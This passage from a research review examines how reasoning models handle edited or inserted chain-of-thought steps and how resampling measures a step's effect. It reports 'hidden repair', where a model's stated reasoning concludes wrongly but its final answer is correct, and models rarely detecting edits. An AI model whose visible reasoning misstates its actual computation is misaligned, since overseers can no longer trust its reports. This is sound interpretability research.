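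To find out whether the Llama model uses surprise to set its uncertainty, Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for a representation of surprise in its activations. They grouped positions by the surprise of the latest token and averaged the activations within each group. Then, without changing the text, they pushed the activations toward one of these averages while the model ran. Pushing toward high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing toward low surprise lowered it.

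The same method had almost no effect when they used the network's representation of its own output entropy. Across targets spanning 0.93 nats, the actual entropy in chat moved by only 0.04 nats. This makes the surprise result more convincing, because it shows that pushing activations toward just any related pattern isn't enough to change the entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey think surprise explains at least part of the effect of a model's own text, but they don't know how the network turns it into uncertainty.

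An improbable sentence can therefore alter the model's predictions without the model identifying it as an edit. The findings don't show which way the final answer will move, because higher entropy gives more probability to less likely continuations, which could lead toward the inserted idea or away from it. Determining whether off-policy steps have weaker effects on answers would require experiments that measure those answers.

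### A clash with the model's plan

The same words can be on-policy after one prompt and off-policy after another. Asvin G. and Lindsey paired open prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". In 50 replies to each open prompt, the chat model repeatedly chose the same few topics, while the base model's choices varied more. The chat model seemed to choose a topic before writing its first word.

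The researchers then began the replies to both prompts in each pair with the same few words, such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to the specific prompt. In all eight pairs, the chat model's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher after the open prompt, where the words conflicted with the topic it would probably have written about. The base model showed the reverse, perhaps because naming a topic narrowed a very open question. The words had the same origin in both conditions and differed only in how well they fit the prompt.

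The chat model could sometimes report the mismatch. Asvin G. and Lindsey told it there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its reply, and asked it to answer the question and then judge whether they had. In five of the pairs, short prefills reliably led it to say that researchers had written the start, with probabilities between 0.56 and 0.99.

To see what this judgment relied on, they replaced the attention state for the user's open prompt with the state for the matching specific prompt. The visible text stayed the same, but the stored request was now for a specific topic, such as haggis instead of any food. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four of the five pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth. When the model had freely chosen its topic, swapping in the state for a different topic could make it wrongly report a prefill in all eight pairs.

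The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the model had finished answering, just before it began to judge the reply. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with the stored request only when it needs to give a verdict. This comparison does not use the representation of surprise. When the researchers applied only the part of the change along the directions representing surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the change reproduced the full effect. Because the two mechanisms are separate, an edit can make a model less certain even if the model never reports it.

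## What do models do with steps they would not have written?

A model that continues from a false line, such as "6 × 15 = 80" in the baker's chain, may ignore the line, repair it or adopt it. A correct final answer is consistent with either ignoring the line or repairing it. The model may also notice the edit, meaning it identifies the line as wrong or as someone else's. Some models remark on an edit without prompting, but researchers usually have to ask.

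### Recovery from seven kinds of edit

The broadest evidence comes from *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It used only problems that every model had solved: 600 from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic. The researchers cut each model's own successful chain at the step nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, discarded the rest and made one of seven edits at the cut. The same model then continued each edited chain eight times, producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

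The last column of the table shows how much longer or shorter the chains became, as the median of the nine models' averages.

| Edit | What the researchers did | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Another model's step | Added a correct step by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model | +6% |
| Paraphrase | Had the Qwen model reword the whole chain up to the cut | −37% |
| Random characters | Scattered characters through the last step until they made up a third of it | +18% |
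| Wikipedia text | Replaced the last step with an unrelated paragraph | +158% |
| Wrong step | Added a step with faulty arithmetic or logic | +16% |
| False fact | Inserted an invented mathematical claim | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | Replaced the last step with the opening of a chain on another topic | +35% |

Von Recum and colleagues counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. By that standard, the models recovered almost completely in most cases across all three subjects. They recovered less well when the edit came early in the chain, and the smallest model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, recovered least. The researchers also added up to five wrong steps to the same chain and let the model reason between them. The two strongest models, EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, still answered more than 99% of the problems correctly.

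These figures probably make recovery look easier than it is. Every model had already solved every problem, so a model that lost track of its reasoning could start again with a good chance of success. Some of the "wrong" steps may also have been harmless. In the paper's example problem, putting a 5 in front of a certain two-digit number gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. In the supposedly wrong step, the new number equals 500 plus the original and is 12 less than nine times the original, and both are true.

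Models often recover by setting the inserted text aside. After a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery was inserted into its reasoning, one model noted that its problem was about a two-digit number and wrote "Let me refocus." Unnecessary reasoning steps also seem to do little damage. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) inserted five kinds of disturbance into the mathematical reasoning of 13 models and found that extra steps lowered accuracy by 0–6%, even in the smallest models.

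A model can use many extra tokens even when it sets the inserted text aside. The Wikipedia paragraph made chains more than 200% longer on average across models, wherever the researchers inserted it. Two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, raised that average a great deal, with increases of more than 600% each. The Phi model's chains became over four times as long after every kind of edit, including the correct step, so dealing with errors can't explain all of its extra text.

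In a further test, von Recum and colleagues edited a chain at the 30% point and had a different model continue it. QwQ-32B was robust on 97–99% of problems, whether it continued its own chain or one from a weaker model. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was robust on 65–68%, even when it continued a chain from QwQ. Whether the final answer was correct depended far more on the ability of the continuing model than on which model had written the earlier reasoning. That is a coarse measure, though, since a model might use another's chain quite differently from its own and still solve an easy problem.

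### Open and hidden repair

To see how the models recovered, von Recum and colleagues used a language model to classify whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unedited chains, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt. The rate rose right after most edits, especially after noise and errors, and returned to normal within about five sentences. For example, after a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

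Doubt was slightly more common in continuations that reached the right answer. To test whether it helped, the researchers added "Wait" immediately after the edit in the logic problems. When the edit was unrelated reasoning near the start of the chain, this raised the share of problems on which models were robust by 20.5 percentage points. When the edit was a wrong step, the gain was less than one point at every position. Models already repaired most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. Prompting doubt seems to help mainly when the model would otherwise have followed the inserted text.

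A model can express doubt after an edit without having identified the edit. After a correct step written by the Qwen model, one model wrote "Wait, actually, that's correct" and continued. Von Recum and colleagues interpret this as recognition of unfamiliar content. The remark could also be an ordinary check, since about one in seven sentences in an unedited chain expresses doubt.

A model can also give the right answer even when its reasoning never corrects an error. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write arithmetic errors such as "3 + 4 = 6" and inserted them into the reasoning of four open models. They then compared the chain's conclusion with the final answer, which reasoning models write separately after the chain ends. In one case the chain concluded that the result was $20, but the final answer was the correct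 $18.

Such hidden repair was common in the three DeepSeek-R1 models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters. On grade-school word problems, 55–78% of their runs reached a wrong conclusion in the chain but gave a correct final answer. Fewer than 6% corrected the error openly. The other model, Qwen3-4B, repaired errors openly more often than it did so silently. On the grade-school problems, 42.7% of its runs had an open repair and 20.1% had a hidden one. On harder competition problems, the figures were 81.9% and 10.8%.

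Hidden repair makes editing experiments harder to interpret. The model seems to have adopted the error if a researcher checks the answer at the end of the chain, but in the same run the inserted line seems to have had no effect if the researcher checks the final answer. Searching the chain for words like "wait" won't reveal the repair.

One explanation for hidden repair is that the model disregards its chain and solves the problem again while writing the final answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question and, separately, by making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". Hidden repair persisted in both cases, and also on new problems that the models could not have memorized. The researchers conclude that the models detect the error internally. However, a chain often restates the problem, so the model could still solve it again when the question is hidden.

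They also found a pattern in the models' activations that correlated with hidden repair. They averaged the activations over final answers that followed a wrong chain and subtracted the average over final answers that followed a correct one. Adding this difference to the activations in other tasks made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. This effect on behavior is stronger evidence for an internal error signal than a correlation alone.

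The models rarely recovered from their own errors in this way. In Phan and colleagues' figures for unedited grade-school problems, the final answer was right only about 5–11% of the time when a chain reached a wrong conclusion. Models may treat inserted errors differently because they would not have written them, but the problems also differed in difficulty. A model's own errors tend to occur on problems it finds hard, while the inserted errors mostly landed on problems it could solve, so the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

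### Adopting foreign text

Small models often follow inserted mistakes. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's experiments, mathematical errors reduced accuracy by 50–60% in small models and by much less in large ones. Larger size helped less with unit-conversion errors, which still reduced accuracy by more than 5% in mid-sized models.

A large model may still fail to recover when the foreign passage is long. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) devised "twin tests" for 15 open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. One of them, the recoverability test, measures whether a model can return to its problem after a distraction. They kept the first 0 to 80% of a model's reasoning and appended the first 20% of a chain that the same model had written for another problem. The appended text is off-policy in Macar and colleagues' sense, even though the model wrote it.

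The 15 models recovered in 74.9% of cases on average on mathematics problems that all of them had solved in eight out of eight attempts. On coding problems, they recovered in 59.1% of cases. AM-Thinking-32B had the best ordinary mathematics score but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much weaker Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%.

Von Recum and colleagues found that some of the same models recovered almost completely from unrelated reasoning. The most likely reason for the difference is the length of the inserted text. They inserted a single opening step, whereas a fifth of a reasoning chain can run to many paragraphs and may establish the new topic firmly enough that the model continues with it.

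In both studies, early edits did the most damage. Li and Goyal suspected that this was because models usually begin by restating the problem, so they repeated the test but kept the first paragraph of the original chain. Average recovery then exceeded 83.5% in 13 of the 15 models. The question was already in the prompt, so the restatement added no information, but it seems to have anchored the later reasoning.

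This may also explain why models recovered poorly in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), which prefilled an unhelpful thought at the start of the chain. Von Recum and colleagues consider that setup closer to an attack through the prompt, because none of the model's own reasoning comes before the inserted thought.

Recovery also depends on training. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct chains from three larger ones, including AM-Thinking-32B. The models trained on AM-Thinking's chains recovered less often than the others, despite scoring similarly on ordinary problems. Reinforcement learning then removed this difference. Two models can therefore react differently to the same edit because one has learned to recover better, even if both rely equally on the original step.

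The other twin test, guidability, measures whether a model can use help from a stronger one. Li and Goyal chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts and began its chain with part of the stronger model's reasoning. Of the mathematics problems that met this threshold for all ten models tested, no model solved more than 9.2%. Of the problems that met it for each model individually, the models solved 26.7% on average, but 18.6% of the guiding passages already contained the correct answer. Models sometimes rejected that correct answer and switched to a wrong one.

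An experimenter who inserts a correct step and sees no improvement can't conclude that the step was useless. The model may have been unable to build on it, or may have abandoned it for a worse idea.

Models can adopt a false final result much more readily than a helpful argument. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) took correct calculations by DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the result but left the steps intact. They then gave models the problem and the altered reasoning. In one example, they changed one digit of the correct product, from 159,973,388,714,262 to 159,973,389,714,262. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication, reached the correct last two numbers to add, and wrote the altered figure as their sum.

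Cui and colleagues tried the same thing on six word problems, changing one digit of the result. Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the false figure every time, OpenAI's o1 did so about a third of the time, and o3-mini never did. DeepSeek-R1 adopted it on three problems and gave no final answer on the other three. Kimi and Doubao kept adopting it even when the prompt included a warning that the earlier thinking was wrong and an instruction to ignore it.

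In the arithmetic problems, models generally resisted the altered reasoning better when more digits had changed. Yee and colleagues likewise found that models recover more often from large numerical errors than from small ones. The models also tended to reason for less time than on the original problem. The evidence is rough because the samples were tiny and the altered reasoning appeared in the user's prompt, labeled as the model's previous thought, instead of in the model's own turn.

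Models can adopt a text's style as well as its claims. When von Recum and colleagues paraphrased a chain, the rewording removed many expressions of doubt, leaving doubt in only 6.8% of sentences. The models then continued just as confidently, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences, half the usual rate. Seven of the nine models wrote shorter chains, by 22–62% on average, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The other two wrote chains more than three times as long.

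Von Recum and colleagues argue that the confident style leads models to check their work less and stop too early. That fits most of the results, but paraphrasing was also the only edit that changed the whole chain up to the cut, so the amount of altered text may have contributed. Either way, if accuracy falls after a paraphrase in tests like those of Lanham and colleagues, that does not necessarily mean the original wording carried hidden information. The paraphrase may have removed the model's cue to check its work.

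### Does repair require noticing?

Although models often recover from edits to their reasoning, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found little sign that four large open models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) could detect them. The researchers altered half of the chains, warned the models that an alteration was possible and asked whether one had occurred. Accuracy was generally only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so, even when the researchers had deleted the last half of a chain or replaced it with another model's. In early experiments without a warning, accuracy was no better than chance.

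The models got better at locating some edits when the researchers told them what kind of change to look for. They found an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5–89.5% of cases, depending on the model, but found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. In a related detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning. The models seem able to spot only material that is obviously out of place.

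The models were also about as good at detecting changes to other models' chains as to their own. Napa and colleagues infer that models detect changes through a general ability to recognize odd reasoning, without special knowledge of their own style. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that a model can process its own text with less uncertainty, but it may not be able to use that difference when asked about an edit.

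Wang and colleagues tested separately whether a model reports that text is not its own (detection) and whether it moves away from the position the text supports (resistance). They used harmless choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings. They then inserted reasoning that favored the other option, let the model finish, and asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

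Claude Opus 4.5 detected alterations to its thinking with a balanced accuracy of 67.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on altered and unaltered text, so guessing scores 50%. Since the model never flagged unaltered text, it must have caught about 35% of the alterations. It resisted 48.6% of all alterations. Across all models, types of alteration and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

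That near-zero correlation is between average rates, so it doesn't rule out a link within one model. Wang and colleagues report how often Opus 4.5 showed detection without resistance and resistance without detection. The other two figures in this table follow from the totals.

| Claude Opus 4.5, altered thinking | Resisted | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the alteration | about 24% | 11% |
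| Did not detect it | 25% | about 40% |

The model resisted in about two-thirds of the cases where it detected the alteration and in just under two-fifths of those where it didn't. This correlation doesn't show that detection caused the resistance. The researchers asked about authorship after the model had finished its reply, so a reversal in that reply could have suggested to the model that the earlier text was not its own. An especially jarring passage could also have caused both the detection and the resistance.

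The 25% in the lower left cell still shows that a model can return to its usual position without reporting an edit. The model may have had some information about the edit in those cases, because detection depends heavily on how researchers ask. Opus 4.5 had to answer the authorship question without reasoning, but it detected 95% of alterations to its thinking under the most favorable conditions that Wang and colleagues tried.

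Models also don't always resist changes they detect. When the researchers altered the start of the visible answer instead of the thinking, Opus 4.5 detected the change but followed it anyway in 28% of cases, and resisted it without detecting it in only 12%. Resistance depends mainly on whether the text clashes with the model's usual preference, so a reasoning step that conflicts with a settled answer may have little effect whether or not the model identifies the step as foreign.

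An answer of "not me" also doesn't reliably show that a model has recognized another's work. In a test on software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work, along with that of other models. Other models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. Opus 4.5 sometimes based its answer on hidden formatting tags that the testing software had added by accident. On a more controlled set of conversations, Opus 4.6 was the best of 14 models at telling original turns from replaced ones. When the researchers only asked models to continue those conversations, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were the only ones that ever mentioned the replacement, and they rarely did.

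Evidence on newer closed models is scarce because outsiders can't prefill their reasoning. To test the Claude models, Wang and colleagues had to put the altered thinking in a visible block within the reply, which may not work like native reasoning. Napa and colleagues expect proprietary frontier models to be the best at detecting edits, so the low detection figures in their study may not apply to the strongest systems.

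Asking a model about an edit may prompt it to look for one. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) avoided this by recording unprompted reactions. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf". Three of the 19 models then judged the replies, each of which could show several reactions.

Between 62% and 97% of replies, depending on the model, became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Models remarked that a word was out of place in 1–46% of replies and still gave the correct answer in 12–48%. When the program inserted "canoe" into a reply about the capital of Australia, one model produced "Canoeberra", then wrote "Wait, I mean" and the correct name. Models said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1% of all replies. When they mentioned the odd word, they usually attributed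 it to a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the question.

These edits were much more disruptive than a single changed reasoning step, because the program kept replacing words even as a model tried to correct itself. They were also made in the answer, not the chain of thought. But the test shows that a model's comments are a poor measure of how much the edits disturb its predictions. For all 19 models, the tokens after a swap were harder to predict than those in an undisturbed answer. The difference was largest for gpt-oss-20B, which remarked on the odd word in 13% of replies, and second largest for Mistral-Small-24B, which did so in only 3%.

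## How does resampling measure the effect of one step?

In resampling, the model itself generates the alternatives to a step. Bogdan and colleagues scored every sentence in a chain of thought by having the model continue many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it, then comparing the two sets of answers.

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) applied an earlier version of the idea to single tokens in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions from seven tasks. At each token of a reply, they substituted each sufficiently probable alternative and sampled several completions from it. They then weighted the completions by their probabilities to get an answer distribution at every token. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable until token 34, where the distribution abruptly concentrated on Mia Sara.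 Some of the tokens that changed the outcome were punctuation marks.

Reasoning traces are too long to make resampling at every token practical. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied have about 29 tokens per sentence, so resampling only between sentences avoids most of the computation. Sentences are also easier than tokens to sort by function, such as planning or calculating.

### Two sets of rollouts

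To score a step, Sᵢ, Bogdan and colleagues do the following:

1. Cut the chain just before Sᵢ and sample 100 rollouts. Each one opens with a replacement sentence, Tᵢ, and ends in an answer, A′.
2. Cut the chain just after Sᵢ and sample 100 rollouts, each ending in an answer, A.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the two answer distributions.
4. Drop the rollouts in which Tᵢ means roughly the same as Sᵢ, and compute the divergence again.

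They call the first result resampling importance and the second counterfactual importance:

resampling importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′) ‖ p(A) )

counterfactual importance(Sᵢ) = KL( p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) )

The condition Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ keeps only the rollouts whose replacement sentence Tᵢ differs in meaning from the original sentence Sᵢ, because we learn little about what happens without a step from a rollout that starts by restating it.

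Bogdan and colleagues use a small embedding model to identify which replacements are different. The model converts each sentence into a vector of 384 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions match and equals 1 when they are the same. A replacement counts as different if its cosine similarity to the original is below 0.8, the median for all pairs of original and replacement sentences in their data.

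Suppose a weak model is solving the baker problem, and we want to score its first step, "I need the total number of rolls first." With that sentence in place, 80 of 100 rollouts end in the correct answer. When the model writes the first step again, 50 of 100 rollouts restate the idea, and 40 of those 50 are correct. The other 50 open differently, for example with "The baker sold 40 rolls", and only 20 of them are correct. These numbers are invented, and we treat all wrong answers as the same answer to simplify the arithmetic.

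Without the filter, 60% of the resampled rollouts are correct, so the resampling importance is

0.6 · log(0.6 / 0.8) + 0.4 · log(0.4 / 0.2) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 ≈ 0.105 nats

With the filter, 40% are correct, and the counterfactual importance is

0.4 · log(0.4 / 0.8) + 0.6 · log(0.6 / 0.2) = −0.2773 + 0.6592 ≈ 0.382 nats

The more common the restatements are, the more they dilute the effect. If the model restated the idea in 90 of 100 rollouts, with the same success rates, 76% of all resampled rollouts would be correct, and the resampling importance would be only 0.005 nats. The counterfactual importance would still be 0.382, but it would depend on just ten rollouts.

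Reversing the order of the two distributions also changes the result, from 0.382 to 0.335 nats in the filtered example. If an answer appears among the resampled rollouts but never among those that contain the step, the formula divides by zero, so researchers have to add a small amount to every count or use a similar fix.

### One sentence that changed the answer

Bogdan and colleagues used R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They ran it ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and chose ten that it solved only some of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each problem, for a total of 20 chains averaging 144 sentences. They ignored the part of each chain after the model had settled on an answer, meaning that more than 98% of rollouts gave the same answer.

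A step can score highly only if the answer is still uncertain, so the choice of problems matters. Du and colleagues found that fewer responses to easy problems, such as grade-school arithmetic, contained a step with a sizable effect, while nearly all responses to hard competition problems contained at least one.

One of the ten problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. A base-16 digit normally corresponds to four binary digits, so the model multiplies five by four and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the number's leading zero doesn't count.

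The share of correct rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, even though sentence 12 contains what looks like the insight the model needs: it should check whether a leading zero might affect the count. In sentence 13, the model suggests converting the number to decimal and working out how many bits the result requires. The share of correct rollouts then rises sharply, and sentence 13 has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace.

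The model then calculates that the number is 419,430 in decimal, which needs 19 bits because it lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹. The model points out the conflict with its earlier answer of 20, repeats the calculation and eventually suggests that leading zeros explain the difference. It was already likely to reach 19 once it had decided to convert to decimal, before it did the calculation or gave the explanation.

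Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Three led to wrong answers, including "Let me think about the conversion process" and one that began translating the first digit as 0110. Two led to the right answer. One of those proposed converting the number to decimal first, which is the same plan as in the original sentence, so a good filter should drop it.

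### Why forced answering credits the calculation

Bogdan and colleagues also scored the traces by forced answering, which Lanham and colleagues called early answering. They sampled 100 forced answers after each sentence and scored the sentence by the KL divergence between the answer distributions just before and just after it.

In the base-16 problem, this method missed the importance of sentence 13, which gives the model a plan but no result. The score rises only when the calculation appears, even if an earlier sentence made that calculation almost inevitable.

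The same difference appears across the 20 traces. A language model sorted the sentences into eight types. Calculations, which made up 32.7% of all sentences, had the largest effects under forced answering. Under resampling, sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty had higher counterfactual importance than calculations or recalled facts. Bogdan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on the same problems.

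The ranking may not hold for all models and methods. When Du and colleagues tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode on, calculations and expressions of uncertainty were the types most likely to have a sizable effect in correct responses. In incorrect responses, final-answer statements were the most likely to have one, although Bogdan and colleagues had found them to be the least important type. Du and colleagues didn't filter replacements by meaning, and they split the text at blank lines rather than into sentences, so several differences could explain the disagreement.

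Forced answering is still useful for finding the point at which a model could stop, because that doesn't require knowing which earlier sentence made the answer likely. Scalena and colleagues used it to study when models commit to an answer, then trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations) to detect that point. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance.

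### Effects on later sentences

The same rollouts can show how one sentence affects another. Bogdan and colleagues subtract the probability that a later sentence, F, appears when the model has replaced Sᵢ with something different from its probability when Sᵢ is present:

importance(Sᵢ → F) = P(F appears | Sᵢ) − P(F appears | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ)

F counts as appearing if any sentence in the rollout has a similarity of at least 0.8 to it.

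In one problem, the model has to work out how many more 4s than 8s are needed to number the pages of a 488-page book. It counts 187 fours and 98 eights and gets a difference of 89, one too few because it missed a four in the units place. Stating this difference raised the probability of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. That remark made the model 32 points more likely to decide to go through each step again. An earlier sentence that added up the 187 fours made a later recheck of the hundreds place 22 points less likely.

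Bogdan and colleagues checked these scores against a second method, in which they blocked the network from drawing on one sentence and measured how its predictions changed in each later sentence. The two sets of scores were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, which mildly supports resampling. The average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, but some disagreement is expected because blocking isolates direct effects while resampling also captures indirect ones. Blocking is also an imperfect standard for judging resampling, because it makes the network process information in a way it never encountered in training.

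### What a low score can mean

Resampling compares a step with what the model would have written instead, not with leaving the step out. In the baker problem, a model that doesn't write "6 × 15 = 90" might write "5 × 15 = 75, and one more tray makes 90". If both lead to the correct answer equally often, the original line has a counterfactual importance of zero, even though the model may need one of the two calculations every time.

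The model may also leave the step out at first and write it a sentence or two later. Bogdan and colleagues' filter checks only the first replacement sentence, so it doesn't catch these cases. Macar and colleagues address this with two measures, resilience and counterfactual++ importance.

Du and colleagues accept that a necessary step can have no measured effect. In their example, a strong model evaluates a logical expression and reaches the correct answer when resampled from any point. A line that evaluates part of the expression may be logically required, but it doesn't change the model's chance of success, because the model was always going to write that line or an equivalent one. They consider a score of zero correct here because the line adds no information about the answer the model will reach. This is reasonable for finding turning points in a trace, but it means a zero score can't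 show that a line is unnecessary.

Filtering is supposed to help with such steps, but it needs enough rollouts in which the step differs. If the model writes something different only 2% of the time, 100 rollouts will contain about two useful ones, and collecting 50 would take about 2,500. Calculations tend to have this problem. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampling a calculation produced a different sentence less often than resampling a plan or an expression of uncertainty. Their sampling settings, a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, make rare alternatives rarer and exclude some. Bigelow and colleagues' method handles this better because it deliberately tries each likely alternative and then weights the results by probability.

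### A crude test of meaning

Whether two sentences count as different depends on the embedding model and the cut-off. Because the cut-off is the median, about half of all the replacements in the data count as different, whether or not half of them really differ in meaning. The same pair of sentences could count as different in one set of traces but not in another. Macar and colleagues also cut at the median but use a different embedding model, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

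Embeddings also capture the general topic of a sentence better than the details that matter in mathematics. "6 × 15 = 90" and "6 × 15 = 80" would probably get very similar embeddings, though the second is wrong and leads to a wrong answer. If the filter drops the wrong calculation as a restatement, it removes the comparison that would show the line's effect. Conversely, a harmless rewording that shares few words with the original may pass as a real alternative and lower the score.

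### Sampling error

If a share p of n rollouts is correct, its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 rollouts, the standard error is at most five percentage points. In the filtered baker example, where 40% of 50 rollouts are correct, it is about seven points. If the filter had left only ten rollouts, it would be more than 15 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that counterfactual importance becomes unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain.

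KL divergence also biases the score upward, because it can't be negative and chance differences between two sets of rollouts increase it. If a step has no effect and there are only two possible answers, comparing 100 rollouts with 100 others still gives an average score of about 0.01 nats. With only ten rollouts left on one side, the average rises to about 0.055, more than half the unfiltered score in the baker example. Steps with few real alternatives can therefore look more important than they are, and the highest of 144 noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate.

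The KL score also doesn't show whether a step raises or lowers the chance of the right answer, and a step can score highly without changing that chance at all. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time with or without a step, but the step raises the chance of one wrong answer from 10% to 30% and lowers that of another from 30% to 10%. The divergence is 0.22 nats, twice the unfiltered score in the baker example.

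For these reasons, Du and colleagues prefer advantage, a signed measure from reinforcement learning. It is the probability of a chosen outcome when the model continues from just after a step, minus the probability when it continues from just before the step. The outcome can be a correct answer or the same answer as in the original trace. In the baker example, the step's advantage for a correct answer is 80% − 60%, or +20 percentage points. Advantage avoids the unreliable filter, but restatements dilute it, as they do resampling importance.

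Du and colleagues drew 50 rollouts at each step and reduced the noise by pooling neighboring steps. They assumed that the probability of the outcome stays level for a while and then jumps, and used an algorithm to find the jumps. If the probability stays level for 20 steps, all 1,000 rollouts from that stretch estimate the same number, and the standard error falls below two percentage points. They counted a jump as consequential if it was at least 95% likely to exceed ten points. Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set for Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning mode off met that standard, and even fewer did with the mode on. Testing each step separately would have produced many false positives, because a response can have hundreds of steps. However, pooling can miss a step whose effect the next step cancels.

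### The cost of scoring a trace

Rollouts that start just after one sentence also start just before the next, so the same set can be used to measure both sentences. A 144-sentence trace has 145 starting points, including the end, so running 100 rollouts from each makes 14,500. A rollout from the middle of a 4,200-token trace has to regenerate about 2,100 tokens. If that is typical, scoring one trace takes about 30 million tokens, roughly 7,000 times the length of the trace. Scoring the study's 20 traces would take about 600 million.

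The computation required grows roughly with the square of the trace's length, because a longer trace has more points to resample from and each rollout is longer. To save computation, Du and colleagues dropped reasoning-mode responses of more than 600 steps, keeping 81%. Even at 50 rollouts per step, a response just under that limit would require about 30,000 rollouts.

### Cheaper estimates

One way to reduce the computation is to spread the rollouts over many traces. In their study of hiring decisions, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" decisions after the sentences in each cluster. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified, for example, strongly shifted decisions toward "no". A single rollout gives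 almost no information about one sentence's effect, but the average over a cluster can be precise. The method therefore measures the effect of a kind of statement and can't identify the turning point in a particular trace.

Another method, from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues' *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), generates no new text. It estimates how much each part of a finished chain affects the probability of the parts that follow. The number of times the network has to process the text grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The paper describes resampling as needing more compute and being less local, since it lets the rest of the chain change. The paper's method is better suited to explaining why the model wrote a particular later sentence, but it doesn't show what the model would have concluded if its reasoning had gone another way, which is what counterfactual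 importance measures.

Asking another language model to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone would take even less compute, but it works poorly. Du and colleagues tested several models this way, and on the main test set the best one scored only about a ninth of the maximum score that noise in the rollouts allowed. Training models for the task raised this to about half for responses that ended in a wrong answer, but only to 10–20% for those that ended in a right one.

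A model's internal activations may contain more of the relevant information. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* trains probes to predict resampling scores from activations and reports reliable accuracy with many orders of magnitude less computation than resampling. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko used more than 10,000 rollouts from one reasoning model to train probes that identify sentences that lock the model into agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion. The probes had a balanced accuracy of 84.6%, and a related predictor explained 74% of the variation in how strongly the model had committed itself. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also looks for importance in activations, but it labels a step important if the step survives a procedure that strips out removable steps. A probe that predicts those labels would not necessarily predict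 resampling scores.

Probes still require resampling, because they are trained on the scores it produces. A probe could also predict those scores fairly well just by recognizing the type of sentence, since plans tend to score higher than calculations and Bogdan and colleagues found that a simple probe can tell the two apart. This complicates the argument in *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* that if activations predict the scores, the scores probably reflect real properties of the model's computation. Comparing the probe with a predictor given only each sentence's type and position, on the same traces, would show how much the activations add to the prediction.

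## What if the model writes a removed step again?

Because counterfactual importance checks only the first replacement sentence, it understates a step's effect when the model soon returns to the same idea.

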